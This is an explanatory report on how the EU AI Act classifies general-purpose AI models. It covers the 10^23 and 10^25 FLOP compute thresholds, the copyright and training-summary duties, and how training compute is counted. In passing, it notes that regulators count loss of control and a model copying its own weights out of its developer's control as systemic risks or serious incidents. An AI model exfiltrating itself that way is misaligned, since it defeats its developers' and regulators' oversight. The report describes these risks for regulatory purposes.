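# Compute thresholds for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and the case for other criteria

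## What the AI Act asks of general-purpose AI models

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Most of it covers AI products and their uses. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on which other companies build their products. Companies that supply these models to the EU market have to document them, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Suppliers of the most advanced models also have to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose.

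A company's duties depend on the kind of model it supplies, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, classifies models mainly by how much computation was used to train them. Authors, publishers and other copyright holders object to this method because it also determines which companies must keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

### Models, systems and providers

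The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). Chatbots and programs that rank job applications are both AI systems. The model is the trained component inside the system, a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to turn an input into an output. It becomes a system when someone adds the other parts, such as a user interface.

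The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, to uses with little or no risk. This scheme fits general-purpose models badly, since the same model may end up in a recipe app and in a recruitment tool. Article 3(63) therefore defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth, as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

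A company that builds its own model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU has the duties for models as well as those for systems. The European Commission explains this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), referred to below as the Guidelines.

The duties for models fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. If company A commissions a model from company B and releases it, A is the provider. A website that only hosts the files for download is not a provider. "Placing on the market" means the first supply in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. In its Guidelines, the European Commission interprets this broadly to include downloads, access through a programming interface, a chatbot on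 a web page, a phone app, and purely internal use if that use is essential to a service for third parties or affects people's rights in the EU.

The rules apply wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before releasing a model there. If a developer supplies a model only to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a product that it then sells in the EU, the developer still counts as the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the customer becomes the provider. A company that alters someone else's model heavily enough can also become the provider of the altered version.

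### The four basic duties

Article 53(1) sets out four duties, in points (a) to (d). The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives them as of 27 July 2026.

Point (a) requires the provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested and the evaluation results. The provider must give this documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation has to cover the model's architecture, its training, testing and validation data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. Only officials see it, and they must keep it confidential.

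Point (b) requires the provider to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may protect its trade secrets when it shares this information.

Point (c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must ensure that the provider uses state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect rights reservations. One policy may cover all of a provider's models, and it applies throughout each model's life, including any further training after release. Point (d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, written on a template from the AI Office.

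### Why points (c) and (d) matter to rightsholders

These two points depend on the EU's 2019 copyright directive, Directive (EU) 2019/790. Training a model involves copying many texts, images and recordings, and EU law normally requires the rightsholder's permission to copy a protected work. The directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which is automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Under Article 4, anyone with lawful access to a work, including a commercial company, may copy it for this purpose without permission or payment.

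Article 4(3) sets the limit. A rightsholder can expressly reserve the right to mine a work, and for material online the proper way to do it is in a form that machines can read. This is the rights reservation, which people in the field often call the opt-out. Once a newspaper has made one, the exception no longer covers its articles, and a company that wants to mine them has to get permission. The newspaper can refuse, or it can name a price. (Universities and museums that mine works for scientific research have a separate exception, with no opt-out.)

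A reservation works only if the people who collect training data look for it and obey it. The newspaper can hardly check whether they did, because it cannot tell from a finished model's weights, which are numbers, whether its articles were in the training data. Point (c) requires the provider to have a policy and the technical means to find reservations. Point (d) helps in part with checking, because it requires a public summary that gives rightsholders a place to start. How much the summary helps depends largely on how detailed it is, since it is not a list of works.

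A company whose model is too small for Chapter V must still respect copyright holders' reservations of rights. The European Commission states that its Guidelines apply only to the AI Act, not to other EU laws. But the Act does not require such a company to keep a copyright policy or publish a summary of its training content, and the Commission cannot fine it for having neither. Without a summary, a publisher will find it harder to learn whether the company used its archive.

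### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source providers from points (a) and (b), but not from (c) and (d). To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The provider must not charge for the model, either directly or in disguised form. In the European Commission's view, a licence fails this test if it allows only non-commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, so some models advertised as open by their makers will not qualify. Qualifying providers based outside the EU also do not need an authorised representative.

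Open models are exempt from points (a) and (b) because those points are about understanding the model, and anyone who has the weights, the architecture and the usage information can already examine it. The Act's drafters also wanted to leave room for research and innovation. However, publishing the weights does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider dealt with copyright, which is the Commission's stated reason for keeping the copyright policy and the summary compulsory for open models.

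### The extra duties for systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risk here means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also lists loss of control over a model among these risks.

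Providers in this class have four duties beyond those in Article 53. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave badly. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

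Under the European Commission's Guidelines, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control. Companies must assess and mitigate risk throughout the model's life, which the Commission takes to begin with the large pre-training run, the long first phase of training that builds the model's general abilities. Much of this work therefore takes place before anyone outside the company has used the model.

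None of the four obligations is about copyright. Points (c) and (d) apply in the same form to every general-purpose model, however powerful, so the lower boundary, where a model first counts as general-purpose, matters far more to rightsholders than the upper one. The upper boundary does matter to open-source providers, because a model with systemic risk loses the exemption from points (a) and (b).

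### Supervision, dates and fines

The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, acting through the AI Office. It can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, order corrective measures up to recalling the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Article 89(2) gives companies that build on a model, but not rightsholders, a formal right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider.

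The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Even then, the Commission does not expect providers to retrain these models or make them unlearn material where that is impossible for past training, where information about the data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify such gaps in its copyright policy and its summary, so rightsholders whose works were used to train older models may get little more than an explanation.

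Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign the code, or signs only part of it, has the same duties under the Act but must demonstrate compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information.

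It is uncertain how strictly the AI Office will enforce the basic duties. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, wanted those staff to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That priority is sensible if the worry is catastrophic risk, but it would probably leave less time to check other companies' copyright policies.

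In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package meant to simplify the law. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 alone, along with the test for systemic risk, the fines for model providers and the 2027 deadline for older models. Its changes for general-purpose models are at the edges:

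- The Commission now judges whether a code of practice is adequate, taking utmost account of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives. It can no longer give a code general validity by a formal implementing act.
- The AI Office has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and this now includes cases where the model comes from another company in the same group.
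- Model providers may, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, process sensitive personal data where they need it to detect and correct bias.

### The two compute lines

The amount of computation used to train a model is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed during training. Each operation is one basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal parts. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second and measures how fast a chip works. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second without a break, they would need about 400,000 years to complete 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and about 40 million years to complete 10^25.

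The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider then has the four duties in Article 53(1), or only those in points (c) and (d) if the model qualifies as open source. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model is one with systemic risk, so its provider must also comply with Article 55 and cannot use the open-source exemption.

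The higher figure has more legal weight because it is in Article 51(2) of the Act. The lower one appears only in the Guidelines, which do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the definition it is meant to clarify.

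## The 10^23 test for being a general-purpose model

The duties in Article 53(1) apply if a company's model is general-purpose as Article 3(63) defines the term. The definition gives no figure for a company to check its model against, but the Commission supplied one in its Guidelines of July 2025.

### The definition and its recitals

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its significant generality and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider releases it. The article mentions models trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", which means they learn from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text. The word "including" introduces this phrase, so self-supervision is only an example, and a company cannot avoid the definition by training its model another way.

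In *General-purpose AI models*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, contrasts general-purpose models with specialised ones, which perform a single narrow task. This distinguishes the model behind ChatGPT from a chess program. It helps less with a model that only writes computer code, or with a small language model that can summarise and translate but does both badly. Article 3(63) does not specify whether summarising an email is a different task from summarising a court judgment, or how often a model may fail at a task and still perform it competently, and it includes no test that a company could run to find out.

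Three recitals help interpret the definition. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its aims. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working document opened for comment in April 2025, includes all three. According to recital 97, the definition should rest on what a model can do, in particular on its generality. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough for many different tasks. Recital 98, the only one of the three with a number, says that models with at least a billion parameters "should be considered" general and competent at a wide range of tasks if they were trained on a large amount of data through self-supervision at scale.

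The one-billion-parameter figure is of limited use because parameters are only one of the signs of generality that the recital allows for. A model with 600 million may still meet the definition. A billion parameters are also not enough without a large amount of training data, and the recital gives no figure for that, a gap the AI Office pointed out in its consultation. The amount of data matters because a model of that size trained on only a few thousand books would be poor at nearly everything, while one trained on trillions of words could hold a conversation and write a passable letter.

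The European Commission considered listing the abilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose, but concluded that models and their uses vary too much. It still wanted conditions that are simple to check, since many companies, some of them small, have to decide whether the rules apply to them.

### How the test works

In paragraph 17 of the Guidelines, the European Commission sets two conditions that together indicate that a model is general-purpose. The first is that its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The second is that it can generate language, either written (including computer code) or spoken, or can generate images or video from text. Failing either condition indicates that the model is not general-purpose.

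Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the conditions is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that fails a condition is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has both qualities. The Commission therefore calls its test an "indicative criterion". Compute and output indicate how Article 3(63) probably applies to a model, but classification depends on the definition in that article.

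Providers apply the test to their own models. A company must notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, but not when one reaches 10^23, and the Act has no procedure for asking the Commission to confirm that a model falls outside the definition. If a company decides its model is too narrow to be general-purpose, it does not publish a training-content summary, and the AI Office learns of the decision only if it checks.

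The criterion covered many models from the start. When the Guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported a count by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch AI had found at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been. The number with duties under the Act was probably lower, since a model also has to be on the EU market, but it still far exceeded the small number of companies that build the most advanced models.

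### Why compute, and why these kinds of output

Recital 98 mentions both parameters and data. The Commission set a threshold for training compute, rather than a minimum for each, because compute combines the two. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger model trained on less. By the Commission's approximation for language models, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and one with ten billion parameters reaches it after about 1.7 trillion.

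The European Commission also considers a model's total training compute "reasonably straightforward" for providers to estimate. A company can estimate it from what hardware it used and for how long, or from the model's size and the amount of data processed in training. To show directly whether a model is general, the company would have to choose a set of tests and defend that choice.

The obvious alternative is benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks on which developers compare their models. In April 2025 the AI Office judged benchmarks too immature to be a reliable criterion, though it accepted that they might help in individual cases. A footnote in the final text allows the Commission to take benchmarks into account later. The Commission also promised to keep looking for other criteria that are easy to apply, especially for smaller companies.

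The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but defends its use as the most suitable approach at present. The AI Office had already called compute an imperfect proxy in the consultation, and gave legal certainty as the reason for using it.

A company whose model is far above or far below the threshold gets that certainty. But under paragraph 20, a company close to the threshold, or with a specialised model well above it, still has to answer the question that the threshold was meant to settle. For example, a developer with a good chatbot trained with 8 × 10^22 FLOP has to judge whether its model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and the Guidelines do not explain how to tell.

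The Commission includes models that generate language because they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It regards image and video generators as narrower, but includes them for a reason close to the one in recital 99: a model that turns any written description into a picture or film can produce many kinds of visual material.

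Recital 99 mentions audio without qualification, but the criterion counts audio only if it contains language. A model that produces only instrumental music therefore fails the output condition regardless of its training compute. The Commission could still treat it as general-purpose under paragraph 20, but only if it found that the model can do a wide range of distinct tasks.

### From 10^22 to 10^23

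The AI Office proposed a lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, in April 2025. Its draft presumed that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training took more compute than that, and not general-purpose if it took less. Both presumptions were rebuttable, meaning that evidence could overturn them. The consultation ran until 22 May. On 30 June the Commission presented a revised version to the member states, and on 18 July it published the Guidelines with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

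The reason for the increase is in a footnote and an annex. Both texts base their figure on the compute used to train models with roughly one billion parameters, the size given in recital 98. The AI Office used four models, which it did not name. Three were language models trained with 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22 and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the fourth was an image generator trained with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. From these, the AI Office concluded that about 10^22 was typical.

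For the final text, the European Commission dropped the two smallest models from the list. Non-commercial groups, such as academic teams and research non-profits, had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover. It kept the other two and added six language models trained with between 1.3 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Seven of the eight models on the new list used at least 10^23 FLOP.

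This is a reasonable way to find out what companies typically do. Recital 98 gives no figure for "a large amount of data", and current commercial practice is one sensible guide to what counts as large. The Act also applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so many university models would fall outside it anyway.

The argument is weaker as an account of what models can do. The Commission left out the research models because of who had made them, without finding that they lacked general abilities. If a company trained an identical model and sold it in the EU, the model would have the same abilities and fall well below the threshold. The threshold also depends on how much text companies choose to use. If they keep training small models on more and more text, the same method will produce a higher threshold at the next revision, even though the older small models will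 be no less capable.

One model on the Commission's own list should count as general-purpose on the wording of recital 98, but not under the 10^23 FLOP criterion. It has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the number in the recital, and its developers trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, a large amount of data by any ordinary standard. Its training compute comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model on the list has only 600 million parameters but passes the threshold because its developers used 36 trillion tokens.

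The increase affects rightsholders too. One of the research models that the Commission dropped had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, the equivalent of 30 million books at 100,000 tokens each. Under the draft, a company selling such a model would have had to either provide evidence that it was narrow or keep a copyright policy and publish a summary. Under the final text, the model falls below the threshold, and the company has those duties only if the model is general enough to count as an exception.

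The output condition also changed. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, presents the change as a clarification, but the result is different for some models. The draft's presumption did not cover speech. One of the AI Office's examples was a model trained only on speech, which counted as general-purpose because benchmarks showed that it could do much the same tasks as a text model. The final version treats speech as a form of language, so such a model meets the output condition directly. Video generators now meet it too. For images, the Commission narrowed the condition to models that generate them from text.

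The Commission also stopped using the word "presumption" for the lower threshold without explaining why. This is probably because a presumption shifts the burden of proof, which is a strong effect for a document that does not bind anyone outside the Commission. At 10^25 FLOP, the Act itself contains the presumption, and the Guidelines expressly place the burden of proof on the provider. They have no rule on the burden of proof at 10^23.

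### The Commission's examples

The Guidelines contain ten worked examples, six of which are in the table below. Each hypothetical model is tested first on compute, then on output, and last on the range of tasks it can competently perform.

| Model | Compute above 10^23 FLOP? | Output condition met? | Wide range of tasks? | Result | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of web text | Yes (10^24) | Yes, text | Probably, given the breadth of its training data | Likely general-purpose | Compute and output together |
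| Language model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | No (10^22) | Yes, text | No | Not general-purpose | Compute |
| Speech transcriber | Yes (10^24) | Yes, text | No | Not general-purpose | Range of tasks |
| Image upscaler, which increases the resolution of pictures | Yes (10^24) | Yes, according to the Commission | No | Not general-purpose | Range of tasks |
| Chess or video-game player | Yes (10^24) | No | No | Not general-purpose | Output |
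| Weather model | Yes (10^24) | No | No | Not general-purpose | Output |

The transcription model shows why the Commission needs paragraph 20. It generates text and was trained with ten times the threshold compute, so compute and output alone don't distinguish it from a chatbot, but it can only transcribe speech. The chess and weather models already fail the output criterion, because neither generates language, images or video from text. Their narrowness only confirms that they are not general-purpose models.

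The Commission's treatment of the upscaler does not quite fit its own test. Paragraph 17 counts image generation only when the input is text, and the upscaler's input is a picture, so it should fail the output condition, as the chess player does. The Commission instead treats it as meeting that condition and excludes it as too narrow. This reasoning is probably left over from the AI Office's April draft, which used the same example but counted any image generation. The upscaler is excluded either way, but the developer of a more versatile image editor that works without text prompts cannot be sure whether the output condition covers its model.

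The other four examples are a text-to-speech model, a model that fills in missing parts of images, a music generator and a sound-effects generator. The Commission excludes all four as too narrow, though rightsholders dispute its treatment of the music generator. The sound-effects model can produce some speech, which the Commission counts as generating language even though the speech does not stay consistent over a brief conversation. The output condition is therefore easy to meet, and output quality matters only when the Commission considers what the model can competently do.

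Six of the ten examples meet both conditions but are excluded under paragraph 20. Specialised models like these are common, so "exceptionally" is an odd word for them. A company that has trained a specialised model with a great deal of compute needs to examine the range of tasks the model can perform, and it would do well to keep evidence of what the model cannot do.

The Guidelines give no example of a model below 10^23 FLOP that is nevertheless general-purpose, although paragraph 20 allows for one. The example at 10^22 FLOP does not help, because the Commission simply assumes that the model is narrow. This leaves little guidance for a developer whose small model is good at many things, or for a publisher who thinks such a model should be covered. The closest guide is the speech model example in the April draft, which relied on a benchmark comparison with models already accepted as general-purpose.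 A similar comparison might persuade the Commission that a small text model is general-purpose, but the Commission has not confirmed this.

The status of models trained only on code is also less clear than it was in the draft. There, the AI Office gave the example of a code model trained with 10^23 FLOP and suggested that its provider could rebut the presumption because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The Commission dropped that example from the final text and added a footnote counting code as text. A code model above 10^23 FLOP therefore meets both conditions, and its provider can no longer cite an official example to support an exemption. The draft's reasoning would be harder to defend now anyway, since a model that writes programs well can also analyse data, solve mathematical problems and operate other software.

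### Legal weight and current status

The Guidelines are not binding, but the 10^23 figure matters in practice because the European Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, assessing each case individually. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, calls the result "a de facto standard for compliance". A company that follows the criterion can expect the Commission to agree with it in most cases. Companies may rely on their own reading of Article 3(63) instead, but they risk an investigation and a fine if the Commission disagrees.

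A company fined by the Commission could take the case to the EU courts. The judges would apply the Act's definition, using the recitals as an aid, and could find that a model above 10^23 FLOP is too narrow to be general-purpose or that one below it is general enough. Disputes over models above the threshold are more likely to reach a court, because a fined provider has both a reason to sue and a clear way to do so. Suing would be harder for someone who thinks the Commission has wrongly left out a smaller model. Rightsholders, for example, have no formal right to complain and would have no fine or other decision to challenge.

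The question of who is covered became more pressing on 29 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of the companies that received them had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office. These companies must now provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Any of them whose model is near 10^23 FLOP, or does only one kind of task, now has a reason to argue that it is not a provider of a general-purpose model.

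The Commission can change the 10^23 figure more easily than the 10^25 one. To change the higher figure, it has to adopt a delegated act, a binding measure under powers the legislature has given it. To change the lower figure, it only has to revise its own Guidelines. It has promised to review the Guidelines as soon as necessary, in light of providers' experience, its own enforcement, court rulings, and changes in technology and the market, and it may amend or withdraw them.

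There is no sign that the Commission has revised the Guidelines so far, although published accounts disagree on their date. The text of 18 July 2025 is formally the annex to a decision approving the content of a draft, which the Commission often does while translations are still under way. The law firm DLA Piper, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), describes the Guidelines as adopted on that day. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a note from the University of Trento, dates them to November 2025. The most likely explanation is that formal adoption followed in November, once all the language versions were ready. The criterion did not change in between, since the Trento note gives the same 10^23 figure, kinds of output and exceptions.

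Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives a third date, 18 July 2026, which would mean a new version. This is almost certainly an error for 2025, since the day and month match the original publication and the article mentions no change in the content. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to 20 July 2026 and has only one entry for general-purpose models, dated 18 July 2025. The Commission's answers to common questions also still give the 10^23 criterion, with the remark that "there may be exceptions".

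## How training compute is counted

In the annex to its Guidelines, the European Commission lets providers choose how to calculate a model's training compute and gives formulas for two methods, one based on hardware and the other on model size and training data. The annex also specifies which kinds of computation count toward the total, and these differ between the 10^23 and 10^25 tests.

### Counting by hardware

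The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and L is the time they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, which the manufacturer publishes. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reached. Over a long run, the chips fall well short of the peak, partly because they spend time waiting for data.

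The Commission's example is an image generator with one billion parameters, which it calls Model B. The developer's published description gives 200,000 GPU hours, which could mean 1,000 chips running for 200 hours or 100 chips running for 2,000. Either way it comes to 720 million chip-seconds, and this figure takes the place of N × L. The chips were Nvidia A100s, with a peak speed of about 300 trillion operations per second. The Commission assumes that they ran at half that speed:

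720 million × 300 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23. The GPU hours come from the developer, but the 50% is the Commission's assumption. In the April 2025 draft, the AI Office assumed 56% for what appears to be the same model and calculated 1.2 × 10^23. At 46%, the result would be just under the threshold. Whether a model of this size crosses the threshold can therefore depend on a percentage that only the developer can measure.

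Chips also have a higher peak speed when they store each number with fewer digits, and the figure of 300 trillion is for a common 16-bit format. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a provider should use the peak speed for the format it trained in. A provider that switches to a less precise format will finish sooner, but its count will stay about the same because the chips still do the same number of operations.

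If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results.

### Counting by model size and data

The architecture method calculates the operations that training requires by multiplying the number of full passes by the operations in each. A full pass consists of a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the model takes in some text and predicts what comes next. In the backward pass, the training program works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, so that it can adjust them all.

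For large language models of the transformer type, the design behind most current chatbots, the Commission offers a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The Commission's formula for training compute is 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission does not derive the 6 and refers readers to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. The backward pass takes about four more, two to carry the error back through the network and two to calculate how each parameter should change. A model with one billion parameters therefore needs about six billion operations for every token of training text.

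The Commission applies the shortcut to Model A, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is three quarters of the lower threshold. The same model would have crossed it with about 4.4 trillion tokens.

D counts a token every time the model processes it, so text used twice counts twice. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on 61 billion tokens, each used 164 times, so the Commission sets D at about ten trillion. Two models with equal training compute may therefore have learned from very different amounts of distinct text.

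The shortcut works only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters process each token, so multiplying by the total would overstate their compute. To avoid this, the AI Office's draft defined P as the number of active parameters. The final version defines P as the total and limits the formula to dense models, so a provider with a mixture-of-experts model has to count the operations in a pass directly or use the hardware method.

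The formula also omits the work of comparing each token with the others in the same stretch of text. The Commission treats this work as negligible if the model has far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens it takes in at once. Even for a model that takes in a million tokens, one twelfth is about 83,000, so any language model near the threshold easily meets the condition. A provider that trains on very long texts should still check the result against its hardware figures, because the omitted work grows with the length of the text.

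The two methods can agree closely. In its draft, the AI Office applied both to a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and got 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP from the architecture and 2.1 × 10^22 from the hardware, a difference of about 6%. The model's developer had published a hardware utilisation of 56%, and the AI Office used this figure for other models whose utilisation it did not know.

### The 30% margin

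A provider may use any method to estimate training compute, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It must also document its method, its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult, for example when a company has to estimate before training has finished. The draft was stricter, accepting approximations without question only if they changed the result by less than 5%.

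For most models a 30% error makes no difference. It can change whether a model meets the 10^23 FLOP threshold only if the estimate lies between about 7.7 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. At the limits of this range, a true figure 30% higher or 30% lower than the estimate would equal the threshold. Model A is just outside the range, since 7.5 × 10^22 plus 30% is 9.8 × 10^22, and Model B is in the middle. For the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the range is about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

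A provider whose best estimate is 1.2 × 10^23 meets the criterion, even though the true figure may be lower, because the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^23. The provider cannot choose the lowest figure in its range, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement. The Guidelines do not cover a provider whose best estimate is slightly below a threshold when the true figure is above it. At 10^23 this is not very serious, since the figure is only indicative. At 10^25 the presumption under the Act depends on the compute actually used, so a company that honestly estimated 9 × 10^24 but used 1.1 × 10^25 has probably still exceeded the threshold.

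According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU relies on the training compute figures that companies report and has no independent technical means of verifying them or of finding out whether a company has disclosed all the relevant training runs. The AI Office does, however, have the power to demand the records behind an estimate.

### Two different counts

Paragraph 118 of the Guidelines gives "training compute" two meanings. (Other paragraphs cite paragraph 115 or 116 instead, which is a numbering error.) For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it means cumulative training compute, which the Commission generally takes to be all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

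A provider therefore uses the narrow count for the 10^23 threshold and the broad count for the 10^25 threshold. Suppose a provider uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10^22 to generate synthetic data, which is text that another model writes for training. The cumulative figure is 1.2 × 10^23, but only 8 × 10^22 went directly into parameter updates, so the model is below the 10^23 threshold.

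The Commission has not been consistent about this. Its online answers to common questions use "cumulative compute" for the 10^23 test, and on that wording the developer in the example would be above the threshold. This is probably loose drafting, since the Guidelines define the two counts explicitly, while the online answer mentions the lower test in passing and refers readers to the Guidelines' annex for what to include. A company in that position would still do well to ask the AI Office.

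The scope of "directly" is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers can take a lot of compute. This compute belongs in the cumulative count because it plainly improves the model, but the Guidelines do not specify whether it contributes "directly" to the parameter updates or only prepares for them.

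### What belongs in the cumulative count

Recital 111 of the Act gives guidance on what to count, mentioning pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data, often to specialise a model or improve its answers). The Commission gives examples rather than a complete list, which it considers impossible because methods change quickly.

| Computation | Counted? | The Commission's reason |
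|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | It updates the parameters directly |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including discarded samples | The developer needed all the samples to find the good ones |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes | None given |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
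| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None given |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | None given |

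If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic text and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. But if the experiment fails and the developer throws everything away, it counts none of that compute. The table lists reward models as excluded. These are separate models that developers train to score the main model's answers.

Recomputation can make the hardware method overcount. Chips often delete intermediate results to free up memory and calculate them again later. The formula 6 × P × D leaves out this repeated work, but a utilisation figure measured from the chips' operations includes it, so the provider is allowed to subtract it.

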